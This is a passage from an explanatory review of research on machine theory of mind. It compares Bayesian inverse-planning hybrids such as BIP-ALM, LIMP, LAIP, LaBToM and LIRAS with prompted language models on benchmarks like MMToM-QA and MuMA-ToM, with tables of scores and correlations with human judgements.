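| Goal with true belief | 90.0 | 62.7 | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| Goal with false belief | 91.7 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 42.7 |
| Goal with updated belief | 83.3 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Goal with future actions | 88.9 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| All | 93.0 | 76.7 | 44.0 | 48.0 |

Three open multimodal models of the time scored between 40% and 47%. GPT-4V's overall score of 44.0% was also close to chance, but it got only 3 of the 75 updated-belief questions right. Guessing would get about 37 right, so GPT-4V must have been following a rule that led it to the wrong answers.

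On the false-belief questions, the model seems to have answered as if people know where everything is. In one, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet, and the question supposes that she wants a cupcake. According to the text, the cabinet holds crisps, a remote control and a bottle of wine. A model that answers as if Jennifer knows this will say that she doesn't expect to find a cupcake there, which leaves her no reason to open the cabinet. The same rule gives the right answer whenever the person's belief is true, which explains the 94.0% in the first row.

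Jin and colleagues suggest that, on the updated-belief questions, GPT-4V answered as if the goal had to be one of the objects in the container the person had just opened. It did not account for the person closing the container without taking anything.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped GPT-4V (45.7%) and slightly hurt GPT-4 (44.7%). Putting two worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 more, raising its text-only score from 48.0% to 66.2%. That closed about three quarters of the gap to the best version of BIP-ALM, which scored 71.7% on the same questions. Jin and colleagues report no meaningful improvement from such prompts for almost all of their baselines, which is true of the weaker models but understates GPT-4's gain. GPT-4's errors remained lopsided, however, with every goal question involving a false belief answered correctly and every one involving an updated belief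 answered incorrectly.

### What BIP-ALM owed to its training and its inputs

BIP-ALM had two advantages over GPT-4V that were unrelated to Bayes' rule. First, it received the simulator's own record of object outlines and body poses, while GPT-4V received eight frames from each video. In the text-only condition, which removes this advantage, BIP-ALM still led GPT-4 by 24 points when neither had worked examples.

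The second advantage was the fine-tuning, because the same procedure had generated both the training and test videos. Without fine-tuning, BIP-ALM's score fell from 75.3% to 65.3% with GPT-J and from 76.7% to 59.7% with LLaMA 2. Both scores are still well above that of GPT-4V, a far larger model, so the Bayesian structure helps on its own.

The versions without fine-tuning still did badly on the updated-belief questions, the worst question type, scoring 16.0% and 29.3%, well below chance. Bayes' rule can't correct bad likelihoods from the language model. If the model rates opening an oven that contains the goal as very likely, and closing it again empty-handed as only slightly unlikely, the posterior will favour the wrong object. Fine-tuning raised the two scores to 56.0% and 72.0%.

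Jin and colleagues also checked whether BIP-ALM had only learned the quirks of the planner. They had three people new to the simulator steer the character through two new apartments, and wrote 120 questions about the resulting 40 videos. BIP-ALM still outperformed GPT-4V on these questions, scoring 77.0% to GPT-4V's 48.9%.

### A second person, who may be lying

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) puts two people in the simulated home. The benchmark has 225 interactions and 900 questions, each with three options. One person may be helping the other, hindering them, or doing something unrelated. In 150 of the interactions, the two also talk.

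With two people, the same behaviour has more possible explanations. Someone who sends a housemate to an empty cupboard may be lying or may be mistaken. To leave a single best answer, each question states some of what is going on in a person's mind and asks about the rest. There are 300 questions of each of three kinds:

- Belief: John asks Mary where the beer is. She suggests the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary was trying to hinder him, where is she least likely to have thought the beer was? The answer is the coffee table, because she meant to mislead him and helped by accident.
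- Social goal: Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet for a magazine, and it isn't there. If she knows what is in the cabinet, is she helping, hindering or indifferent? She is hindering.
- Belief about another's goal: David leaves a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The best answer is that Sarah thought David wanted it on the coffee table and was trying to help. Whether David did want it there doesn't matter.

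MuMA-ToM's clips last about 36 seconds, and its texts average 136 tokens (word fragments), compared with 1,595 in MMToM-QA. This makes the scenes easier to follow but the information less complete. The text contains only the conversation or one half of the events, and the video shows the rest. There is no list of where all the objects are. Shi and colleagues tested 18 people on a sample of 90 questions, and they scored 93.5%.

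### LIMP

Three people worked on both MMToM-QA and the later MuMA-ToM. MuMA-ToM introduces a new hybrid, LIMP (language model-based inverse multi-agent planning), which keeps the overall structure of BIP-ALM but replaces most of its components.

LIMP first combines the content of the video and the accompanying text into a written transcript, the fused text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o lists those in the text and merges the two lists. GPT-4o also fills in missing details. For example, if Gemini's list has only "grabs some object" and the conversation was about juice, GPT-4o infers that the object is juice. This step raised the accuracy of the recovered actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o then infers the starting state from the actions. If someone took a carrot out of the fridge, for instance, the carrot was in the fridge at the start.

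Next, GPT-4o turns each answer option into a hypothesis $H$ with three parts: what the person believes about the home, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. Finally, it estimates how likely each of the person's actions $a_t$ and utterances $u_t$ would be if $H$ were true:

$$P(H \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; P(H)\,\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid h_t, s_0, H)\; P(u_t \mid h_t, s_0, H)$$

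Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $h_t$ is everything that both people did and said before step $t$. BIP-ALM explicitly tracks where the person might expect to find an object, while LIMP relies on GPT-4o to infer from the history what each person could know. LIMP also uses ordinary language instead of BIP-ALM's hand-designed symbols, so it needs no fine-tuning.

GPT-4o does better as a part of LIMP than when it answers the question itself. Shi and colleagues argue that this is because language models are good at producing behaviour that fits a given state of mind, but much worse at inferring the state of mind from the behaviour. For instance, a model can easily write the lie that a hindering person would tell. It can therefore also recognise that such a person is unlikely to give a truthful answer, such as saying there is a potato in the fridge after putting one there.

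The results, again as percentages of correct answers, are below. Guessing would score 33.3.

| | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| BIP-ALM | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 | 33.9 |

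The prompted models could often infer what a helpful person believed, but they did poorly when the person was hindering someone. In one case, Jessica knows there is no beer in the fridge but tells Michael to look there for one. Gemini classified her as helping, because she had answered his question.

GPT-4o still scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions, so misperceiving the actions was not the main cause of its errors. Removing inverse planning from LIMP lowered its score by about 21 points, to 55.3%. These results are clearer evidence than the comparison between CLIPS and GPT-4V, which did not separate perception from inference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 45.2%.

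But LIMP depends heavily on its backend model. When Shi and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to estimate the likelihoods, the score dropped to 33.0%, which is chance. Those likelihoods were of little use because the model lacked the concept of hindering. LIMP can also go wrong at its first step. Gemini's description of one scene included Michael taking wine from a bathroom cabinet, which he hadn't done. LIMP then inferred that the wine had been there all along and that the woman who sent him there was telling the truth.

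### Why BIP-ALM fell to chance

BIP-ALM went from 76.7% on one benchmark to 33.9% on the other. (Its three scores in the table average 35.3%, so one of the published figures may be slightly off, but either total is close to chance.)

The main reason is that BIP-ALM can't represent the answers. Its hypotheses consist of one person's goal, such as getting a cupcake, and that person's belief about where things are. They can't include wanting to hinder someone, or thinking that David wants his book on the coffee table. This is the problem described earlier, in which the observer's hypotheses don't include the true explanation.

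Other mismatches probably made things worse. BIP-ALM uses a fixed set of symbols designed for one person searching an apartment. It also can't fill in facts that the video leaves out. This limitation mattered little in MMToM-QA, where the text lists the apartment's contents.

Shi and colleagues ran BIP-ALM as Jin and colleagues had trained it, without using MuMA-ToM's 1,030 training videos, so the result doesn't show how well a retrained version would do. Retraining would have improved its action likelihoods for two-person scenes, but someone would still have had to add the missing variables by hand.

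The prompted models needed no such work. GPT-4o could attempt the new questions as they stood, though it scored only 50.6%. LIMP is more flexible than BIP-ALM because it works in ordinary language, but its designers still chose its three mental variables for this benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues later tried to automate that choice with AutoToM, which they tested on both benchmarks.

Both benchmarks are also narrow. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists their household settings and synthetic videos as the main limitation and notes that MuMA-ToM covers only two people and three social goals.

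### What small models gain

LIMP performed very poorly with an 8-billion-parameter backend, and BIP-ALM needed 20,000 training examples to get good likelihoods from small models. Gelpí and colleagues tested whether small models can perform well without such training if the task is simple enough. They used the restaurant setting described earlier, in which a diner's route reveals his preferences, this time with ten routes, seven backend models and five runs of each combination.

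Their hybrid, LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), prompts the backend model separately for each hypothesis about the diner's preferences, to predict what he would do next if he had them. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. The researchers also tested four versions with less and less of this structure. In one, the backend model also did the arithmetic. In another, it received the whole LAIP procedure in a single prompt. The last two used ordinary step-by-step prompting and direct prompting.

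They compared every version with a hand-written Bayesian model of the diner. In that model, the diner expects each restaurant to be open with probability 0.95 and takes the shortest route to his favourite, except for a 1% chance of a random move. The table shows each version's correlation with that model's probabilities.

| Backend model | LAIP | LAIP, arithmetic by the backend model | LAIP steps in one prompt | Step-by-step prompting |
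|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All seven models' answers were significantly related to the correct ones with LAIP, but none were with step-by-step prompting. Even Llama 3 8B scored higher with LAIP (0.55) than GPT-4o did with step-by-step prompting.

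Gelpí and colleagues conclude that LAIP helps small models most, but this is true only of the part that moves the arithmetic into code. That change made no difference for GPT-4o but raised Gemma 2's correlation from about zero to 0.68. The pattern is less clear for LAIP as a whole. Compared with direct prompting, it raised the correlation by 1.06 for GPT-4o mini, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Llama 3 8B. Small models improved from useless to mediocre, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini improved from poor to excellent.

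The GPT-4o row gives the best evidence on whether hybrids will keep their lead. When GPT-4o received the inverse-planning procedure as instructions, it scored 0.80 in a single response, without code. This suggests that much of its trouble with ordinary prompts came from not using the right method, and that a model that used the method unprompted would need a hybrid less. Among the smaller models, only GPT-4o mini could follow the instructions well enough to benefit.

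A correlation with a hand-written model is only as meaningful as that model, and the researchers had no human answers for this task. They also tested LAIP on MMToM-QA, using GPT-4 as the backend model and only the 300 goal questions in text form. It scored 67.5%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 61.7% for BIP-ALM with GPT-J. GPT-4 improved most on the updated-belief questions, from 2.7% alone to 80.4% with LAIP. BIP-ALM had needed fine-tuning to get above chance on these. LAIP may have managed without it because GPT-4 first reasons about what the person would do and only then assigns probabilities. On the goal questions with a false belief, though, LAIP scored 46.6%, compared with 68.0% for BIP-ALM.

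A last experiment dropped the fixed list of actions. Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has watched her choose lunch four times. Alice could have what she likes only once; on another day, for example, she was ill. GPT-4o wrote twenty hypotheses about her tastes and, for each lunch, six possible actions. Code then weighted the likelihood of each action by how closely it resembled her actual choice. LAIP gave a probability of 0.37 to two of Alice's true favourites, Thai and Indian food, while direct prompting gave them 0.05 and favoured cheap or plain food. This is a single scenario with a simulated Alice, but it shows how a likelihood can give less weight to a choice that circumstances forced on someone.

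### Steering a large model with a small one

BIP-ALM's small models had learned how people behave in the simulator but had little other knowledge. Large general models have more knowledge of the world but, without fine-tuning, make the mistakes described above. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a "scalable Bayesian planner". This planner keeps BIP-ALM's symbols and method of comparing hypotheses, and changes only the source of the action likelihoods.

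They fine-tune a small model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 simulated videos, first to predict the person's actions and then to prefer effective actions over ineffective ones. They don't train the large model at all. Instead, they measure how fine-tuning changed the small model's probability for an action, and apply the same change to the large model:

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{large}}(a)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(a)}$$

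Each $\pi$ is a model's probability for action $a$, given the state, goal and belief, and $Z$ makes the results add up to one. In an invented example, a person who wants a salmon has just opened an oven with a plate in it. The large model gives closing the oven a probability of 0.6 and taking the plate 0.4. Fine-tuning changed the small model's probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, which are ratios of 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the combined probability of closing the oven is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.16), or about 0.86.

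With Llama 3.1 405B as the large model, the hybrid scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, and BIP-ALM scored 76.7%. The first figure averages the seven question types, and the second averages the belief and goal halves. When both are calculated the same way, the gap is about five points. The scores below indicate where the gain came from. All are averages over the seven types (for Llama 3.3, recalculated from the published scores for each type).

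| Source of the action likelihoods | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, not fine-tuned | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, steered by the 8B model | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, steered by the 8B model | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned directly | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 81.1 |

Using a model fifty times larger raised the score by 4 points, while fine-tuning the small model raised it by more than 10. Much of this difference comes from the updated-belief questions, which involve inferring what a person believes after closing a container without taking anything from it. Larger size did not improve performance on these questions, and even the 405B model scored 21.3% without fine-tuning.

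Zhang and colleagues present the results as evidence that increasing model size keeps improving performance, but the newer Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did about as well as the 405B model. Steering Llama 3.3 was less than 2 points better than fine-tuning it directly. Direct fine-tuning had worked badly for Llama 3.1 70B (71.9%), which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of finding good training settings for large models.

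They also tested the hybrid in five new settings, including outer space and a medieval castle, without further training. The version with the 405B model scored between 79.7% and 80.5%, almost as well as in the apartment. This test is milder than the one BIP-ALM failed, because the new settings seem to be no harder than the apartment (an untuned 70B model did at least as well in them) and the questions are still about kinds of beliefs and goals that the hybrid can represent.

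The same study includes early results for reasoning models. On the text-only version of MMToM-QA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4, 77.8% for the hybrid model and 82.5% for people. Most of the improvement over GPT-4 came on questions that GPT-4 had nearly always answered wrong. On false-belief questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% and o3-mini 48%, up from GPT-4's 12%. On updated-belief questions, they scored 45% and 39%, up from 3%. The newer models no longer followed the misleading rules that GPT-4 did, but they still did no better than guessing on these two question types. Both models date from early 2025, and the MindZero paper has since tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on the same benchmark.

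## Agreement with human judges: NIPE, LaBToM and LIRAS

Scores on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM count correct answers and don't measure the system's confidence. Lance Ying and collaborators instead tested three hybrids, NIPE, LaBToM and LIRAS, by how closely their probabilities followed people's average ratings of the same goals and beliefs. They chose this measure for LIRAS because the questions had no answer key (Ying, Truong et al., 2025, *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*).

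Graded ratings can also reveal biases that raise a model's score on tests with a single right answer. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stating outright what a character thinks makes language models better at false-belief stories and worse at true-belief ones. The word "think" may bias a model toward answering that the character is wrong. This would raise its score on a benchmark made up mostly of false-belief stories. True-belief stories reveal the bias, and so do ratings of many different statements, because a biased model will rate some implausible ones too highly.

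### NIPE: turning a story into a planning problem

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) started from a written description rather than the exact map that CLIPS received. In the scenario, Alice is on a game show and wants one of three trophies, some of which are behind locked doors. The text describes the course, the rules and what Alice has done so far, and the task is to judge how likely she is to want each trophy.

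NIPE's backend model is GPT-3.5, which translates the text into code. It sees two or three examples of such translations, and NIPE discards any output that won't run. Three kinds of sentence need translating:

- Layout. "The bronze trophy is behind a red door" becomes a condition, and ordinary code then generates a grid map that satisfies it.
- Rules. These go into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation that lists each action with what it requires and what it changes. If a key only opens doors of other colours, the requirement for unlocking a door is that the two colours differ.
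- Actions. "Alice picks up two keys" becomes a subgoal she has reached, while "Alice walks three steps east" becomes three moves.

The rest is the inverse planning described earlier. Each trophy's prior probability is inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it, which favours nearby trophies.

In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. Suppose that each step and each pickup costs 1 and that $\beta$ is 1 (values chosen here for illustration). Collecting the gold, silver and bronze trophies then costs 3, 4 and 6, which gives priors of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Alice's first three steps south almost rule out gold but fit the other two equally well, so the probabilities become about 0.6 for silver and 0.4 for bronze. On the fourth step she walks past the silver trophy when she could have picked it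 up, which changes the probabilities to about 0.2 for silver and 0.8 for bronze.

People and NIPE both favoured bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured silver, which would have been reasonable one step earlier.

The NIPE researchers wrote 18 scenarios and recruited 46 people, who rated how likely each trophy was to be the goal on a scale from 1 to 7. NIPE's posteriors correlated with the average ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. NIPE itself used a version of GPT-3.5. The people and the models all received the same text, so this comparison avoids the problem with GPT-4V, which had to read the map from a picture.

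GPT-4 did well when any key opened any door or when colours had to match. When the key and door colours had to differ, its correlation with people's judgments fell to nearly zero. In one of these scenarios, gold and silver are behind a yellow door, bronze is behind a red one, and Alice picks up a yellow key, so she must be after bronze. GPT-4 rated gold and silver 6 and bronze 1, explaining that the yellow key would open the yellow door, even though the prompt had just stated that yellow keys can't open yellow doors.

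That explanation came after the ratings, so it couldn't have improved them. Ying and colleagues didn't try asking for reasoning before the ratings, but list it as future work. They also gave NIPE more help with the game than its general design suggests. They restricted the kinds of map it could generate, and in their published example of rule translation, the backend model could rewrite only the action of unlocking a door.

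### LaBToM: checking a sentence about someone's beliefs

NIPE infers goals and assumes that Alice knows the course. LaBToM (language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind) also infers beliefs, then uses them to evaluate sentences such as "she thinks the key might be in box 2". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies LaBToM to Doors, Keys & Gems, the game also used for CLIPS, but with some of the keys hidden in boxes. The player may be right, wrong or unsure about what each box contains.

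The backend model, Llama 3.1 8B, first translates the sentence into a formal language that has operators for "believes", "knows", "might" and similar words. Each operator is a test on the probability that the player assigns to a statement:

| Expression | The player's probability for the statement |
|---|---|
| might, could | at least 0.20 |
| may | at least 0.30 |
| likely | at least 0.70 |
| believes | at least 0.75 |
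| must, certain | at least 0.95 |
| knows | as for "believes", and the statement is true |

"She thinks the key might be in box 2" becomes believes(player, might(key in box 2)). The word "might" replaces the usual threshold for "believes" with its own, so the sentence is true if

$$\Pr(\text{player},\ \text{key in box 2}) \ge 0.20$$

The translation step only allows outputs that are grammatical in the formal language. On 125 sentences that the researchers had translated by hand, 91% of its translations were equivalent to theirs. Translating straight into probability comparisons, without the operators, worked only 42% of the time, although the two notations can express the same things. Evidently, a small language model can translate "might" into a symbol for "might" much more reliably than it can translate the word and unpack its meaning in the same step.

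The next step is to infer the player's probabilities from her moves. LaBToM considers every combination of goal, box contents and initial belief, and each belief consists of three equal units of probability spread over the possible contents. For simplicity, suppose that there are two boxes, the player needs the one key, and she stands midway between the boxes, five steps from each. Then she takes a step towards box 1. Her expected cost for each move averages over where she thinks the key may be. With $\beta = 1$, this gives:

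| Her probability for box 2 | Likelihood of the step towards box 1 | "Might be in box 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | false |
| 1/3 | 0.66 | true |
| 2/3 | 0.34 | true |
| 1 | 0.12 | true |

The average likelihood is 0.37 over the three beliefs that make the sentence true, and 0.88 for the one that makes it false. LaBToM's rating for a sentence $\varphi$ compares the two:

$$\text{rating}(\varphi) = \frac{P(\text{actions} \mid \varphi)}{P(\text{actions} \mid \varphi) + P(\text{actions} \mid \text{not } \varphi)} = \frac{0.37}{0.37 + 0.88} = 0.30$$

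The stronger claim that she thinks the key *is* in box 2 is true for only one of the four beliefs and gets a rating of 0.16.

This formula gives every sentence a 50% chance of being true before the player moves. If the four beliefs were equally likely at the start, "might be in box 2" would begin at 75%, because three of them make it true, and fall to 56% after the step. Ying and colleagues chose to start at 50% because people seem to rate a claim above the midpoint only if they have evidence for it. With hand-made translations, that choice raised LaBToM's overall correlation with people's ratings from 0.78 to 0.81.

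### What people wrote and how they rated it

The researchers had 42 people watch the player move through mazes and write sentences about what she believed, either at that moment or at the start. They removed unsuitable sentences, leaving 469, and showed a selection to 198 other people, who rated how likely each was to be true as the animation went on. Each of the 20 scenarios had five sentences about current beliefs and five about initial beliefs, with two in each set of five chosen to be implausible.

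GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received an image or video of each scenario. Some prompts added a written account of the player's moves, including which boxes she approached or passed, and human ratings of the four other sentences for the same scenario. The researchers also tested two simplified versions of LaBToM. In one, the player always knows where the keys are. In the other, she can't plan to fetch a key first and just tries to move closer to her gem.

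LaBToM's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.76 overall. GPT-4o reached 0.52 with all the extra help, and Gemini reached 0.23. The version of LaBToM that doesn't plan scored 0.40, and the version with only true beliefs scored 0.10.

The table divides the results by sentence type, and a sentence can belong to more than one type. LaBToM's figures use the hand-made translations, so they measure only its inferences and are slightly higher than the full system's. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini come from the prompts with all the extra help, and Gemini was given video.

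| Sentences about | LaBToM | No planning | True beliefs only | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current beliefs, all** | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Possibility ("might", "must") | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Probability ("likely", "unsure") | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Compound claims ("box 1 or 3") | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge ("knows") | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
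| **Initial beliefs, all** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Possibility | 0.84 | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Probability | 0.81 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Compound claims | 0.78 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| Knowledge | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The gap is widest for initial beliefs. Noticing that the player has looked in a box and found it empty often helps in judging what she thinks now. Judging what she thought at the start requires inferring what would have led her to that box, which is inverse planning. The version of LaBToM that doesn't plan drops from 0.60 to 0.20 for the same reason.

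GPT-4o's typical mistake was to rate a sentence at 0.8 or more when people considered it quite unlikely, so it was poor at using evidence against a claim. Like the human raters, LaBToM lowered its ratings more for some claims than for others. In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and turns back towards box 3. Both people and LaBToM then lowered their ratings for the claim that she believes box 3 is empty. They lowered their ratings for "she initially believed that box 3 was empty" less sharply, because she might have changed her mind.

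Poor perception explains at most part of GPT-4o's difficulty. The written account already described where the player went, and replacing the image with the PDDL description that LaBToM uses lowered the model's correlation for initial beliefs from 0.41 to 0.20. CLIPS's developers had suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic map. This result is evidence against that for GPT-4o, at least when the map is written in a planner's notation. Saad and colleagues got good results from the same model using plain coordinates.

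Correlation doesn't measure how far off a rating is, which matters for an assistant. LaBToM's ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.195 on the 0-to-1 scale. The version that doesn't plan differed by almost the same amount, 0.200, although its correlation was far lower (0.47 against LaBToM's 0.81, both with hand-made translations). LaBToM used the ends of the scale more than people did, so its ratings moved in the right direction but often too far. Ying and colleagues don't report the average difference from people's ratings for GPT-4o.

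### LIRAS: writing the model on the fly

For LaBToM, the researchers still wrote the rules of the game and decided which beliefs to consider. LIRAS (language-informed rational agent synthesis) leaves both to the backend model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The input is the same set of instructions that human participants read, plus an animation. LIRAS then works in four steps:

1. The backend model writes the environment in PDDL, including what each action requires and changes.
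2. It writes a description of the agent, listing the goals she might have, whether she can see everything, what may be hidden from her, and how costly each kind of move might be.
3. It looks at the animation one grid square at a time and writes code for what each square contains. Ordinary code then works out which actions would turn one frame into the next.
4. A general inverse-planning program infers whatever the question asks about, such as goals, beliefs, how much the agent wants something, or how much she dislikes a type of terrain.

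The second step determines what kind of inverse planner LIRAS uses. If the instructions say that the agent can see the whole map, LIRAS leaves beliefs out of the model. BIP-ALM failed on MuMA-ToM because its variables were fixed, and choosing variables to suit the task is one way to avoid that problem. LIRAS uses the same prompt for every task, with a single toy example.

Ying and colleagues took two tasks from earlier psychology experiments. One comes from the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of alien terrain and may collect packages, and participants judge how hard each terrain is to cross and how much she values each package. The remaining tasks are versions of Doors, Keys & Gems with different rules: the ordinary game, one where a door needs two keys, one where keys can be reused, one where a key opens only doors of other colours,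 and one with two cooperating players. The researchers recruited 20 people for each version.

The baselines were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both with step-by-step prompting, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Each model's scores were based on the average of three answers. An ablated version of LIRAS wrote the same environment and agent models, but Gemini then answered the question directly, without the inverse planner. The researchers also tried AutoToM, but it accepts only text, and the language models they used to describe the animations made too many mistakes.

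| Correlation with people | LIRAS | o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | LIRAS without inverse planning | Half of the raters against the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | – |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 | – |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | – |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.17 | 0.02 | −0.08 | – |
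| Gems, ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gems, different-coloured keys | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The average over the nine rows is 0.77 for LIRAS, 0.63 for o3 and 0.14 for GPT-4o. The gain from GPT-4o to o3, which coincided with a single generation of reasoning training, is much larger than the gap between o3 and LIRAS. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, found a similar pattern on a task that doesn't involve theory of mind. People and language models first gathered evidence and then decided what it showed, and longer reasoning brought large gains in the second step.

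On the gem puzzles, o3 and LIRAS are almost level except when keys can be reused. The last column shows how well two halves of the raters agree, which is a rough guide to how high a score can usefully go. Both systems are around that level on most versions, so these puzzles can't say much about which is better. LIRAS's clear lead is on the food trucks and the value of packages. (The paper describes o3's average on the two older tasks as 0.63. That is its average over all nine rows, and on the older tasks alone it is 0.53.)

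One reusable-key puzzle illustrates o3's weakness there. The player walks up and turns right. Under the ordinary rules, someone who wanted gem A would have gone for the nearer blue keys on the left, so people favoured gem B. If keys can be reused, a single key on the right opens both doors to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally. LIRAS made the same adjustment. o3 reversed the pattern, rating the two gems similarly under the ordinary rules and favouring B when keys could be reused.

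The experiment doesn't settle whether o3 had trouble interpreting the images or reasoning about them. The ablated LIRAS shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash can't do the inference even with a complete symbolic model, but o3 didn't have that model and had to read the images itself. The results are also from mid-2025, and o3 is no longer close to the best reasoning model available.

LIRAS fits human judgements slightly less well because it writes its own model. On the food trucks, it matched people's judgements of beliefs about as well as the model Baker and colleagues built by hand, but it matched their judgements of desires less closely. It is still limited to grids, and the researchers had to give it the grid's size and the possible actions, although the baselines received the same information.

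### Pan and Bergen: what a question reveals about the speaker

Someone who asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" usually seems to believe that Julian does. The impression is weaker if the question uses "think" instead of "know". *Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (Pan and Bergen, 2025) compared three OpenAI models with a Bayesian model on inferences of this kind. The Bayesian model inverts a model of how a speaker chooses words. It isn't an inverse planner, because it contains no environment, actions or route to a goal.

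A typical item states a fact, such as that Julian is German, and then has Paul ask someone whether John knows that Julian dances salsa. The participant or language model rates from 0 to 1 how certain Paul is that Julian dances salsa. In other versions Julian is Cuban, which makes him more likely to dance salsa.

The Bayesian model belongs to a family called Rational Speech Act models. It imagines a speaker who weighs five possible questions, including plain "Does Julian dance salsa?", and tends to choose one that conveys their belief well without needless words. The listener then reasons backwards from the question $u$ to the speaker's degree of belief $b$:

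$$P(b \mid u) \;\propto\; P(u \mid b)\,(1 - q) \;+\; P(b)\,q$$

Here $q$ is the probability that Paul is really asking whether Julian dances salsa. If he is, his wording reveals little about his own belief, so the listener uses the prior $P(b)$. If he is really asking about John, his wording is evidence about that belief, so the listener uses $P(u \mid b)$.

Pan and Bergen used each system's ratings to predict people's ratings and compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. The Bayesian model scored 222, GPT-4 309, GPT-4o 342 and GPT-3.5 380. Adding the Bayesian model's ratings significantly improved predictions based on any language model's ratings, but no language model's ratings significantly improved predictions based on the Bayesian model's.

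But the result depends on the verb. For "know", GPT-4's ratings were on average indistinguishable from people's, while the Bayesian model's were 0.14 too high. For "think", the language models' ratings were between 0.16 and 0.25 too low, and the Bayesian model's were 0.22 too high. The Bayesian model still did best overall because its ratings rose and fell with people's, and the method of comparison corrects for a constant error. The low ratings for "think" may come from a tendency described in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, where the word leads a model to treat whatever follows it as doubtful.

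The Bayesian model also had an advantage, since the researchers had estimated its three free parameters from human ratings of similar questions. Pan and Bergen conclude that human-like inferences of this kind might require explicit representations of belief. However, they tested only three language models, none with reasoning training, which is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general.

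### Are people the right standard?

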